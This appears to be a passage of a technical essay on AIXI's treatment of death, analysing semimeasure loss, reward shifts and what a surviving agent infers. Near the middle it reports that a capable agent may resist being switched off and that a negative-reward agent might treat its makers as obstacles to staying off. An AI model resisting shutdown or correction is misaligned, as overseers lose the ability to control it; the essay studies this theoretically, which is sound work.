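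AIXI would not be sure that the cliff is deadly. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/5 to this cliff hypothesis and 4/5 to a lake hypothesis, in which the jump ends in deep water and brings a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. The loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its hypotheses' losses, so the jump has a loss of 1/5 and action a still has none.

| After the jump | Cliff (weight 1/5) | Lake (weight 4/5) | Mixture |
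|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| Reward 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| No percept | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

AIXI's actual class always contains something like the cliff hypothesis. For any history, some program prints exactly the percepts so far and then stops. That program may be very long and its weight tiny, but the weight is not zero. So after every history and action, AIXI assigns some probability to receiving no further percept. Premise 3, that AIXI assigns zero probability to its own end, therefore fails along with premise 2.

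Martin and colleagues say that an agent dies in cycle t if it takes an action a_t and the environment returns no percept e_t. The loss is the probability that this happens. They call it death because a policy accepts only histories that end in a percept, so it gives no next action for a history that ends in a_t. In the picture with two Turing machines, the environment q never writes the next percept, and the agent p waits at the shared tape forever.

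Bensinger objected to Xia's symbol for death because AIXI would expect more symbols after it. This objection doesn't apply to a missing percept, which is not a symbol and can't be followed by anything. A longer history can never be more probable than the shorter history it extends, so if the percept in cycle t has probability 0, all later percepts do too. Semimeasures therefore can't represent an interruption as missing percepts followed by more percepts, but this isn't necessary. If somebody switches a robot off for a year and then on again, its next percept arrives in the next cycle, because t increases by one with each percept, however much time passes between them.

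Any pattern of dangers fits some semimeasure, as Martin and colleagues point out. Unlike the lifetime m and the discount γ, the loss can depend on what the agent does, so dropping the anvil can have a loss of 1 and leaving it alone a loss of 0.01. (They also consider a second definition, death as entry into a death-state, which bears on what an agent stands to lose.)

### A finite life as an ordinary outcome

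Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem about what a semimeasure is to argue that when probabilities add up to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is the probability of something rather than a mistake.

The key is to read ν(x) as the probability that the whole sequence begins with x. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, reads semimeasures the same way. A sequence that begins with x either goes on to another symbol or stops at x. According to the theorem, any semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure P, whose possible outcomes are all the finite sequences and all the infinite ones together. P has no gaps, and its probabilities add up to 1. The two are related by

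ν(x) = P(the sequence begins with x, whether or not it ever ends)

P(x and nothing more) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa)

where a runs over the possible next symbols. The second line is Wyeth and Hutter's version of the loss. It is the probability of getting as far as x and ending there, whereas the loss in the cliff example was the probability of ending for an agent that had already got that far. Dividing the former by ν(x) gives the latter.

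In their simplest example, ν gives the empty string probability 1 and every string of n ≥ 1 symbols probability 2^(−n−1). The first symbols 0 and 1 each have probability 1/4, which leaves 1/2 unassigned. No more probability is lost at later symbols. For example, 00 and 01 each have probability 1/8, which adds up to the 1/4 for 0. The corresponding P gives probability 1/2 to the empty sequence and 1/2 to an endless series of fair coin flips.

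For an agent, one first fixes the policy and then treats each action-percept cycle as a single symbol. Wyeth and Hutter describe a perilous environment with two actions, in which action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time. Under the policy that always takes action 2, the agent receives no percept with probability 1/2, exactly one with probability 1/4, exactly two with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so an endless history has probability 0. Under the policy that always takes action 1, the history is certain to be endless. The agent's choice of policy therefore determines the probability distribution over how long it lives.

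The idea predates the theorem. Leike wrote in 2016 that semimeasures correspond to probability measures over finite and infinite strings, and credited this to work from 2007 and 2008. Wyeth and Hutter call the proof a routine application of a standard result. They added an explicit formula and a proof that P is unique, which they needed to assign a value to each finite history. Finite histories were thus a possible outcome for AIXI well before Bensinger wrote his dialogue in 2014.

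The theorem also supports Cyan's answer to Bensinger, who doubted that a halting program could represent the death of a single agent. P assigns probabilities to histories of the agent. In a history of 500 percepts, the 501st never arrives, and this leaves open what happens elsewhere.

### Versions of AIXI that cannot expect an ending

Premise 2 does hold for some close relatives of AIXI, and a small change to the definition is enough to produce one.

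The usual change is normalisation, which Solomonoff proposed. After each history and action, one divides the probability of every possible percept by their sum:

ξ_norm(e | h a) = ξ(e | h a) / Σ_e' ξ(e' | h a)

The results add up to 1, and the ratio between any two of them stays the same. For the jump off the cliff, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25, the same probabilities as under the lake hypothesis. The cliff hypothesis is still in the class, with a weight of 1/5, but the normalised agent expects the same from the jump as it would if the cliff hypothesis didn't exist. The agent is certain that a percept will follow, so premise 3 is true of it, and premise 2 is in effect true as well.

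Alternatively, one can keep only the hypotheses that are measures. Martin and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but see no need for it. For Solomonoff's theory, Leike and Hutter describe a mixture that discards every program whose output is finite. This is more drastic than normalisation, because a program that prints a million symbols and then stops contributes to the first million predictions of a normalised mixture but to none in this one.

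Discarding these programs also makes the mixture harder to compute. No program can compute the ordinary mixture exactly, but it is limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* reports that normalisation preserves this property, but that restricting the mixture to programs with endless output removes it for at least some universal machines. Leike thinks that a model of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it. A designer who wanted an AIXI whose percepts never stop would probably normalise.

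| Version | Are there endings in the class? | Probability of no next percept |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with semimeasures | Yes | Always above zero |
| AIXI with a normalised mixture | Yes, but without effect | Zero |
| AIXI restricted to measures | No | Zero |
| AIμ with μ a measure | No | Zero |
| AIμ with μ a semimeasure | Only if μ has one | The true probability |

The literature doesn't always distinguish these versions. Hutter's AIμ uses a measure, while Martin and colleagues use the version with a semimeasure. Leike first defines an environment as a function that returns a full probability distribution over percepts, then presents Hutter's semimeasures as an equivalent definition, but the two are equivalent only when no probability is lost. A reader who learned about AIXI from the first definition would reasonably conclude that percepts never stop, and would find the anvil argument much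 stronger than it looks under the second. Even with semimeasures, the value calculation can still exclude histories that end, since one of Hutter's formulas counts only the rewards in histories that never end.

### Termination, defect or ignorance

So far, the loss has represented the chance that the percepts stop. The mathematics allows this interpretation but doesn't require it. *On the Computability of AIXI* uses it only informally, to describe environments that have "ended", and explicitly stays out of the philosophical debate over whether to expect such endings. Wyeth and Hutter describe two alternative interpretations.

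The termination view has been called "mainstream". It treats each semimeasure as a literal account of how the percepts might come about, and one of these accounts may be true. In the cliff example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to never perceiving anything again if it jumps.

A second view treats the loss as a defect in the predictor. On this view, mixing hypotheses is a good way to pool their predictions, even if none of them is true. A program that stops printing has simply failed to supply a prediction, and this is not a sign of danger to the agent. It would be better to divide the missing 0.2 among the possible percepts, but Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to do so. Normalisation is the most common proposal, and they express some hope that someone will find a philosophically justified version.

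They themselves propose treating the loss as ignorance. In the theory of imprecise probability, an agent that knows too little to settle on one probability distribution works with a set of them, called a credal set. Here the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing 0.2 could belong entirely to a reward of 1, entirely to a reward of 0, or to any mixture of the two. The agent then needs a rule for choosing when it has a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

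| Reading | Reward 1 after the jump | Reward 0 | No percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defect, repaired by normalisation | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |

The last column matters most for the anvil argument. On the ignorance reading, every distribution in the credal set assigns probability only to infinite sequences, so the agent is certain that another percept will come and unsure only which one. The agent is also certain of this after normalisation. Premise 3 is therefore false on the termination reading, but true on the ignorance reading and after normalisation. In the latter two cases, the agent could still fear the anvil, but only if it expected bad percepts afterwards.

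Martin and colleagues have a fair case for termination. Their definition fits the ordinary meaning of death, since the agent no longer perceives or does anything, and it can express any pattern of danger. These are reasons to think that a semimeasure can describe an agent's chances of dying, but they don't show that the loss in AIXI's own mixture is a sensible estimate of those chances. Hutter, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, wrote with Wyeth in 2025 that they were not aware of strong arguments that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

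In one variant of Solomonoff's mixture, loss can arise without anything ending. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, penalises slow programs by dividing a program's weight for a string by the number of steps the program takes to print it. Leike notes that the resulting loss is substantial. For example, if a program prints a 0 at every step for ever, its weight is divided by 1 for the first symbol, by 2 for the first two, and so on. If this were the only program, half of the remaining probability would be lost between the first symbol and the second, and a tenth between the ninth and the tenth. It would make little sense to call this loss a chance of death, because the program never stops. AIXI doesn't use the speed prior, and loss in its own mixture does come from programs that stop. Still, anyone who equates loss with death needs an argument that depends on where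 the loss comes from.

### A stuck program and a falling anvil

The question for AIXI is therefore whether any of the programs that stop amounts to a belief about an anvil.

Some hypotheses in which the percepts stop don't involve physical harm to the agent. The program that looks for an even prime greater than 2, for example, gets stuck because there isn't one. *On the Computability of AIXI* contains another such environment, built for a proof about how hard it is to compute AIXI's choices. At one point the agent has two actions. The first brings a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. The second brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle if a certain search through the whole numbers succeeds, and otherwise the environment ends. An agent that took this hypothesis seriously would have a reason to worry about the second action, but that reason would be unrelated to physical dangers such as falling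 objects.

Other programs get stuck at the same point whatever the agent does. They raise the probability of an ending equally for every action, so, like the discount, they don't make the anvil look worse than any other action. An AIXI that assigns an ending a probability above zero can therefore be just as reckless as one that rules it out, unless that probability is higher for the anvil than for the alternatives.

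A third sort of program does make it higher. This program simulates the physics of AIXI's surroundings, including the camera and the computer, and prints a percept each time the simulated camera delivers a reading. It takes AIXI's actions as input, so it doesn't have to simulate how AIXI chose them. If AIXI drops the anvil, the simulated camera breaks, and the program keeps running but prints nothing more. Formally it is as stuck as the program that looks for even primes, but it gets stuck because the anvil fell, and it would have gone on printing otherwise. AIXI also has good reason to trust this program, because the same simulated physics would have correctly predicted what AIXI saw when anvils fell on other machines. I think this is enough to count as a belief that the anvil is deadly.

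Such a program also weakens Bensinger's reply that an ending needs a special halting rule, which makes the program longer and so less plausible. Its single instruction is to wait for the next reading and print it, and the ending follows from the physics without a halting rule.

A rival program could run the same simulation but print, at regular intervals, whatever is at a fixed place in the simulated computer's memory, whether or not the computer still works. After the anvil destroys the computer, this program would print garbage for ever. Both programs produce the same percepts until the blow, so no earlier experience can favour one over the other, and their relative weight until then depends only on their lengths.

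Suppose that only these two programs are left, that the one that waits for a reading is b bits longer, and that the garbage happens to include the usual average reward of 0.5. AIXI then assigns a probability of 1/(2^b + 1) to the anvil ending its percepts. In the earlier example with 1,000 cycles, a probability of about 1 in 5,000 was enough to stop AIXI from dropping the anvil. AIXI therefore doesn't drop it if the program that waits is up to 12 bits longer, but at 13 bits the probability falls to 1 in 8,193 and AIXI does. Twelve bits is a small margin, since switching universal machines can easily change the difference in length between two programs by more than that.

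## What AIXI expects to gain or lose when the percepts stop

AIXI gives some probability to an ending after every action, but this restrains it only if it values an ending less than continuing. The earlier anvil example counted the missing rewards as zero, and on that basis a risk of about 1 in 5,000 was enough to stop AIXI from dropping the anvil. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's usual value formula always gives an ending a value of exactly 0, whatever scale the designers use for rewards. Death is therefore the worst outcome for AIXI if its rewards are positive and the best if they are negative.

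### Why an ending is worth zero

Martin and colleagues' second definition of death is entry into a death-state, where the agent receives the same percept, e^d, forever. Only the reward in e^d matters, because the agent collects it in every later cycle but can no longer use the observation to affect anything.

An environment could contain both kinds of death. To show that they come to the same thing for the agent, Martin and colleagues turn any environment μ into a second environment, μ′, whose percepts never stop:

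- They add a new percept, e^d, with a reward of 0.
- Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it had in μ.
- The new percept gets the semimeasure loss, the probability that μ left for no percept at all.
- Once e^d has appeared, it appears again in every later cycle with probability 1.

The probabilities in μ′ always add up to 1, so μ′ is a measure. The agent enters the death-state in μ′ exactly as often as its percepts stop in μ.

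An agent that counts two cycles without discounting expects the same total reward in μ and μ′. In μ, it receives a reward of 1 in the first cycle with certainty. In the second, it receives another 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise no percept arrives, so it expects 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. In μ′, the first cycle is the same, but the second brings either a reward of 1 or the percept e^d, which has reward 0, each with probability 1/2. The agent therefore expects 1 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1.5.

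According to the theorem, the two values agree for every policy and every environment. The proof starts from the value of a policy with the recursion written out:

V = Σ_k γ_k Σ_(e_1…e_k) r_k · μ(e_1…e_k ‖ a_1…a_k)

Here r_k is the reward in cycle k, γ_k is the discount on that reward, and the policy supplies the actions. The inner sum runs over every possible sequence of percepts in the first k cycles. In μ′, the sequences that contain only ordinary percepts have the same probabilities and rewards as in μ. The others end in e^d, because e^d is always followed by e^d, so r_k is 0 and they add nothing. The sum for μ′ therefore equals the sum for μ.

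The proof does not require μ to be the true environment, so the theorem also applies to AIXI's mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter point out that the value of a policy under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under each hypothesis. So in the earlier example of the cliff and the lake, AIXI values the jump at 1/5 · 0 + 4/5 · 3/4 = 0.6 if only the next reward counts.

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes repairing AIXI with either a symbol for death that repeats forever once it appears or programs that halt. By the theorem, both repairs lead AIXI to the same choices if the symbol comes with a reward of 0 and the probabilities match. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't need to represent death explicitly to reason about it effectively. AIXI can avoid a deadly action because the action's value is low.

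### When AIμ avoids death and when it seeks it

AIμ knows the true environment μ, which here may be a semimeasure. Suppose that some action a' is certain to end the percepts, which means certain death for the agent. Every term in the sum for the value of a' then has probability 0, so a' is worth exactly 0, whatever the agent had planned to do afterwards.

If no reward is ever negative, no action can have a value below 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value, which must then be positive. That action has a higher value than a', so AIμ doesn't take a'.

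If every reward is negative, any action that might bring a percept is worth less than 0, because the percept would carry a negative reward. The deadly action is worth 0, so AIμ takes it. Martin and colleagues call this agent suicidal.

The first result assumes an action with non-zero value to exclude cases where the agent has nothing to decide. In those cases the agent is indifferent to death, because it expects a reward of 0 in every cycle for the rest of its life and so loses nothing by dying now. For the same reason, the second result requires rewards strictly below 0. If rewards range from −1 to 0, death is still the best possible outcome, but an endless run of zeros is just as good, so an agent that can have one has no reason to prefer death.

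The results also apply only when death is certain. Suppose that one action guarantees a total reward of 0.001, while another kills the agent with probability 0.99 and otherwise brings a total of 1. The second has an expected total of 0.01, so AIμ takes it even though no reward is negative. For AIXI, death is never completely certain, because its class always contains some hypothesis in which the next percept arrives. The two theorems therefore don't determine AIXI's choice, which depends on how the probabilities and rewards balance.

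The anvil example shows how much the sign matters. AIXI expected 0.5 in each of 1,000 cycles, or 0.6 in the first cycle if it dropped the anvil. Subtract 1 from every reward. Leaving the anvil alone is now worth −500. If p is the probability that the percepts stop after the first cycle, dropping the anvil is worth

−0.4 − (1 − p) · 499.5

which is greater than −500 for every p, and rises as p rises. If AIXI is sure that the anvil will kill it, dropping the anvil is worth −0.4. The belief that restrained AIXI when its rewards were positive now gives it a reason to drop the anvil.

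Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this deliberately. A very capable agent's drive to preserve itself may lead it to resist being switched off. An agent with negative rewards would have the opposite drive. It would keep working while it was too weak to destroy itself, and once it became competent enough, it would end its own operation instead of improving itself further. The designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden act or a limit on its abilities, which a clever agent might find a way around.

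They call the proposal tentative, and they grant that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that designing a safe way for it to destroy itself is hard. Another difficulty is that a robot that somebody switches off and later restarts receives its next percept with another negative reward. An AIXI of this kind would therefore want to make sure that nobody could ever restart it, and its makers might be an obstacle to this.

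### How moving the zero changes a choice

Designers normally don't have to worry about where zero lies on the reward scale. If μ is a measure, adding the same number d to every reward adds d · Σ_k γ_k to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same. Leike and Hutter remark that this holds only for measures. When percepts can stop, the agent receives the extra d only in the cycles it lives to see. The value of a policy then changes by

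d · Σ_k γ_k · (probability that the percept in cycle k arrives)

The sum is the agent's expected lifespan under that policy, with later cycles discounted. A positive d rewards the agent for staying alive, and a negative d penalizes it for doing so. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the agent's preferences among policies, because an ending worth 0 is still worth 0.

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the safe action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, unless the interaction ends first, which happens with probability 1/2 each time. The discount on cycle t is 2^(−t), so the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

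An agent that always takes action 1 receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, which is worth 1 in total. An agent that always takes action 2 has a probability of 2^(−t) of receiving its reward in cycle t. Its value is

Σ_t 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy is better. It is also better than any mixture of the two actions, so AIμ would always take action 1.

If we now subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1, while the dangers and the difference between the rewards stay the same. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky policy is worth −(1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −1/3, so AIμ switches to action 2. The discounted lifespan is 1 under the safe policy and only 1/3 under the risky one, so subtracting 3 per cycle lowers the safe policy's value by 3 and the risky policy's by 1.

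This can happen even when every reward is positive. Adding d to every reward makes the safe policy worth 1 + d and the risky one (2 + d)/3, so the risky policy is worth more when d is below −1/2. If d is −0.6, action 1 gives a reward of 0.4 and action 2 gives 1.4. The safe policy is then worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47, so AIμ takes an even chance of death in every cycle. Adding 10 to the original rewards has the opposite effect, making the safe policy worth 11 and the risky one 4.

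The choice flips because the rewards have moved and the value of an ending has not. Martin and colleagues note that designers can fix this value themselves by adding a death-state to the environment and setting its reward explicitly. In the perilous environment, a death-state that pays 0 changes nothing, by the equivalence theorem. If its reward shifts along with the others, it becomes −3. The risky policy then receives −1 in cycle t with probability 2^(−t) and −3 otherwise:

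Σ_t 2^(−t) · [2^(−t) · (−1) + (1 − 2^(−t)) · (−3)] = −1/3 − 2 = −7/3

The safe policy is again better, with a value of −2. Both values are 3 below their original levels of 2/3 and 1, as they should be in an environment whose percepts never stop.

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to every history, including the finite ones, so a designer can decide separately how bad it is to die after each possible life. The function has to be continuous, which here means that the utility of dying in cycle t must approach the utility of living on as t grows. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose that dying at any time earned a fixed bonus and that every cycle of life also added some utility. The agent would always do better to die one cycle later, but if it put off dying forever it would miss the bonus, like the agent in Hutter's button example.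 A penalty for death must also shrink over time, as it does when the penalty comes from a discounted death-state.

### The worst way to fill in the missing probability

The analysis so far treats the loss as a chance of death. On Wyeth and Hutter's ignorance reading, the agent has a credal set instead of a single distribution, so each policy has a range of possible values and the agent needs a rule for choosing between policies.

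The rule uses the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s for set functions that don't add up as probabilities do. For these semimeasures, the integral equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. The agent therefore picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

The agent in the earlier example receives a certain reward of 1, then has a half chance of another. On the ignorance reading, a second percept is sure to come, but for half of the probability the agent knows nothing about its reward. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case assigns 0 to all of that half, so the value is 1.5, the same as before. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value always equals the standard value when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation of any history that might have ended is then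 an endless run of zeros, which adds nothing to the value, just as a missing percept adds nothing.

In the perilous environment, 0 is not among the rewards. A percept carries either 1 or 2, so the worst that can follow a possible ending is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The risky policy then receives 2 in cycle t with probability 2^(−t) and 1 otherwise, which gives

Σ_t 2^(−t) · [2^(−t) · 2 + (1 − 2^(−t)) · 1] = 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3

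The safe policy has no missing probability, so it is still worth 1, and the agent prefers the risky policy. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet value exceeds the standard value here, but the difference is large enough to reverse the agent's choice.

The integral itself gives the same number by a different route. For a total reward that is never negative, it is

∫_0^∞ ν(total ≥ b) db

where ν(total ≥ b) is the probability of a total of at least b. A history that might stop counts towards it only if every continuation would reach b. Under the risky policy every endless history pays at least 1 in total, so the first unit of reward is certain. The next half requires the first percept to arrive, which has probability 1/2. The next quarter requires the second percept as well, which has probability 1/4. The integral is therefore 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + …, or 4/3.

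The pessimistic rule recommends action 2, even though it is the more dangerous action, because none of the distributions in the credal set contains an ending. On this reading action 2 isn't dangerous, since the worst it can bring is a reward of 1 forever, which action 1 is certain to bring.

Shifting the reward scale doesn't change which policy the Choquet rule prefers. Every history in the credal set is endless, so subtracting 3 from every reward lowers every value by 3, and the risky policy still has the higher value, −5/3 compared with −2. The rule is sensitive to which rewards a percept could carry. If the designers add a percept with a reward of 0, the worst case becomes an endless run of zeros and the risky policy's value falls from 4/3 to 2/3, even if the environment itself gives that percept no probability. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the loss as ignorance doesn't by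 itself justify assuming the worst.

An AIXI whose rewards run from 0 to 1 behaves the same whether it expects that its percepts may end (death) or is certain of another percept but does not know which, and plans for the worst one (pessimism under ignorance). It has the same reason to leave the anvil alone in both cases.

### When an ending also cancels earlier rewards

Hutter originally defined the value of an agent with no last cycle by a different formula, which Leike and Hutter call iterative. They call the usual one, which comes from the recursion, recursive. For a measure the two agree. For a semimeasure they don't, because the iterative formula counts a reward only if the history that contains it never ends:

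lim_(m→∞) Σ_(e_1…e_m) ν(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) · (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m)

The recursive formula weights each reward by the probability of reaching that reward's cycle. Here, the whole sum of rewards is weighted by the probability of reaching cycle m, and m goes to infinity. If the agent has a finite lifetime, m is fixed at the agent's last cycle.

With a lifetime of two cycles, the agent with a certain reward of 1 and a half chance of another has a recursive value of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Only one history reaches the end of the second cycle. It has probability 1/2 and a total reward of 2, so the iterative value is 1/2 · 2 = 1. The iterative value is 0.5 lower because its formula leaves out the first reward the agent receives in the history that ends early.

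Leike and Hutter show that the iterative value formula can lead to a bad choice. In their example, action α brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Action β brings a tiny reward ε, followed by zeros for ever. Action α has the higher expected reward, and its recursive value is 1 if the first reward has a weight of 1. But no history that begins with α goes on for ever, so its iterative value is 0, and an agent that uses the iterative formula takes β however small ε is.

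Although they describe the iterative formula as one that "conditions on surviving forever", it does not make AIXI take its survival for granted, so it does not support the charge of immortalism. An agent that assumed it would survive would value the two-cycle example at 2, as a normalised agent does. The iterative formula keeps the risk of 1/2 and makes death worse, because death also wipes out any planned rewards that would have come before it. If rewards are never negative, an iterative AIXI is therefore more averse to death than a recursive one. The difference is small in the anvil example, because the only reward at stake before the ending is the first 0.6. AIXI refuses to drop the anvil once the risk exceeds 1 in 4,995 under the recursive formula and 1 in 5,001 under the iterative one.

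The equivalence theorem fails for the iterative formula. Adding a death-state with reward 0 makes every history continue forever, so the cancelled rewards count again and the value in the two-cycle example rises from 1 to 1.5.

The iterative formula can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent is certain to get a reward of 1 in the first of two cycles. In the second, it can take a safe reward of 0.4 or a risky action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise kills it. Before the first cycle, the safe plan is worth 1.4 and the risky one 1/2 · 2 = 1, because the formula counts the first reward only if the agent survives the second cycle. After the first cycle, the formula no longer includes that reward, so the safe action is worth 0.4 and the risky one 0.5, and the agent takes the risky action. Under the recursive formula, the risky action is better by 0.1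 at both times.

According to *On the Computability of AIXI*, Hutter's iterative definition was a natural adaptation of the search that game-playing programs use, which follows each line of play to its end and then adds up the rewards. This causes a problem only when a line can end early. Leike and Hutter changed to a recursive formula mainly for computability. With non-negative rewards, looking further ahead can only add to the recursive value, but it can lower the iterative value, because a history already counted may turn out to end, and its rewards then drop out of the sum. As a result, a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on a nearly optimal policy for recursive AIXI, while for at least one universal mixture no program can do this for the iterative version.

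Negative rewards remove part of the recursive formula's advantage. Wyeth and Hutter point out that with negative rewards, a program can no longer approximate the value from below on the termination reading, because each newly found continuation may reduce it.

In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 2 is sure to die eventually, so that policy's iterative value is 0 on either reward scale. For each formula, the table gives the value of always taking action 1, then the value of always taking action 2.

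| Formula | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 and 2/3: safe | −2 and −1/3: risky |
| Recursive, with a death-state that shifts too | 1 and 2/3: safe | −2 and −7/3: safe |
| Iterative | 1 and 0: safe | −2 and 0: risky |
| Choquet | 1 and 4/3: risky | −2 and −5/3: risky |
| Normalised | 1 and 2: risky | −2 and −1: risky |

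## What AIXI infers from having survived

AIXI starts out giving every action some chance of ending its percepts. Each percept that arrives is evidence about that chance, because a hypothesis under which the percept was certain gains weight over one that gave it a probability of 0.9. According to theorems by Martin and colleagues, an AIXI that keeps living becomes nearly certain that it will go on living, even in a dangerous environment. If they are right, AIXI may learn to expect its own survival, but it doesn't assume it from the start.

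### Three theorems about survival

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its semimeasure loss is zero after every history and action, and risky otherwise.

If the true environment μ is safe and computable, then by Hutter's convergence result the predictions of ξ approach those of μ. μ's probabilities for the next percept sum to 1, so the sum of ξ's must approach 1, and the probability ξ leaves for no percept must approach 0. AIXI therefore correctly concludes that it is safe. This first theorem holds for any sequence of actions.

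If μ is risky, AIXI's class also contains μ_norm, a normalised version of μ in which a next percept always arrives. To get a program for μ_norm, one can add an instruction to the program for μ that draws again whenever a chance event would leave the agent without a percept. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts in the same proportions, so only the fact that a percept arrived can distinguish them.

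The second theorem says that the weight of μ relative to its twin never rises. When AIXI takes action a after history h and receives any percept, the ratio changes as follows:

new ratio of μ to μ_norm = (1 − L_μ(h a)) · old ratio

The factor in brackets is the chance of survival under μ. The ratio falls if the cycle carried danger and otherwise stays the same. The more danger AIXI has survived, the more it favours the hypothesis that there was none, and the more its behaviour can differ from that of AIμ, whose model includes the danger.

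The third theorem says that, in a computable risky environment, the predictions of ξ converge to those of the twin. The proof shows that the expected squared differences between the two sets of predictions, summed over all cycles, total at most ln 2 · K(μ_norm). Because this bound is finite, the differences must shrink to zero. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle therefore goes to zero, along the actions it actually takes, "with μ-probability 1". This proof depends on AIXI's particular weights, whereas the second theorem holds for any mixture that includes both μ and its twin.

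### Twenty survivals

Suppose an agent starts with only two hypotheses, equally weighted. Under the risky one, it has a 10% chance of dying in each cycle, and under the safe one it can't die. After the agent survives n cycles, the weight of the risky hypothesis is 0.9^n / (0.9^n + 1).

| Cycles survived | Weight of the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of death in the next cycle | Chance of lasting this long if the risky hypothesis is true |
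|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the risky hypothesis is true, an agent that has survived 20 cycles underestimates the danger by a factor of nine. Nothing it can observe will correct the error, because only its own death would favour the risky hypothesis over the safe one.

The agent has a 95% chance of surviving the first cycle, after which the risky hypothesis has a weight of 47.4%. It has a 5% chance of dying, after which an onlooker with the same two hypotheses would be certain that the risky one was true. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.95 · 47.4% + 0.05 · 100% = 50%, the weight at the start. Under Bayes' rule, the expected weight after an update always equals the weight before it, but the agent never makes the update that would follow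 its death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, which occurs when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

In their abstract, they go further and say that the agent's belief that it will survive increases over time. The second theorem doesn't establish this, because it compares μ only with its own twin. A risky hypothesis can still gain weight relative to other hypotheses that predict the percepts badly. Suppose every percept so far has been a 1, and the agent began with a weight of 98% on a safe world that produces 0s and 1s at random, 1% on a risky world that produces only 1s and kills the agent with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and 1% on the risky world's safe twin. After ten survivals, the random world's weight has fallen to 7% and the risky world's has risen to 24%. The estimated chance of death has risen from 0.1% to 2.4%, even though the twin gained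 weight relative to the risky world in every cycle. By the twentieth survival, the estimate has fallen to 1.1%.

### Living for ever without being immortal

The theorems concern only the actions that AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with the cliff example. They say that AIXI will never jump, which assumes that the cliff hypothesis has enough weight to deter it. AIXI then always takes the safe action, which carries no danger, so its survival is no evidence against the cliff hypothesis. If AIXI began with a weight of 1/5 on the cliff and 4/5 on the lake, it still has those weights after a million cycles and still gives the jump a 1/5 chance of killing it.

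Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. An immortal agent would survive whatever it did, and AIXI could become sure of that only by taking risks and surviving them. In this example a single jump would be enough, because any percept after it would reduce the weight of the cliff hypothesis to zero. (The cliff hypothesis has no twin of its own after the jump, since normalising it would mean dividing 0 by 0. The lake, or some other hypothesis with a percept after the jump, has to take the twin's place.)

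As a result, two agents that start with the same beliefs can end up with very different ones. Suppose both think an action might carry the 10% danger from the table, and so put its risk at 5%. For the reward on offer, one will accept a risk of up to 4% and the other up to 6%. The cautious agent never takes the action, so its estimate stays at 5% for life. The bolder one takes it, and if it survives 20 times, it puts the risk at 1.1% and would take the action for a much smaller reward.

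An agent that stays away from the cliff can still lose its belief that the cliff is deadly. Suppose it considers two hypotheses with equal starting weights. Under the first, the cliff is deadly and each ordinary cycle carries a 0.1% chance of death. Under the second, the percepts never end. After the agent survives 5,000 ordinary cycles, the weight of the first hypothesis has fallen from 50% to 0.7%, and the estimated danger of the cliff has fallen with it. AIXI's class also contains hypotheses under which ordinary cycles are harmless but the cliff still kills, and surviving ordinary cycles does not lower their weight. AIXI's final estimate of the cliff's danger therefore depends on how long the programs for these hypotheses are compared with the programs for worlds in which the percepts never end.

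### What "with probability 1" asserts

A claim holds with μ-probability 1 when the measure μ assigns a total probability of 0 to the histories in which the claim fails. In a risky environment some histories end, and an agent whose history has ended has no estimate that could go to zero. The measure P that Wyeth and Hutter construct covers both finite and infinite histories, so we can use it to check what the third theorem implies about both.

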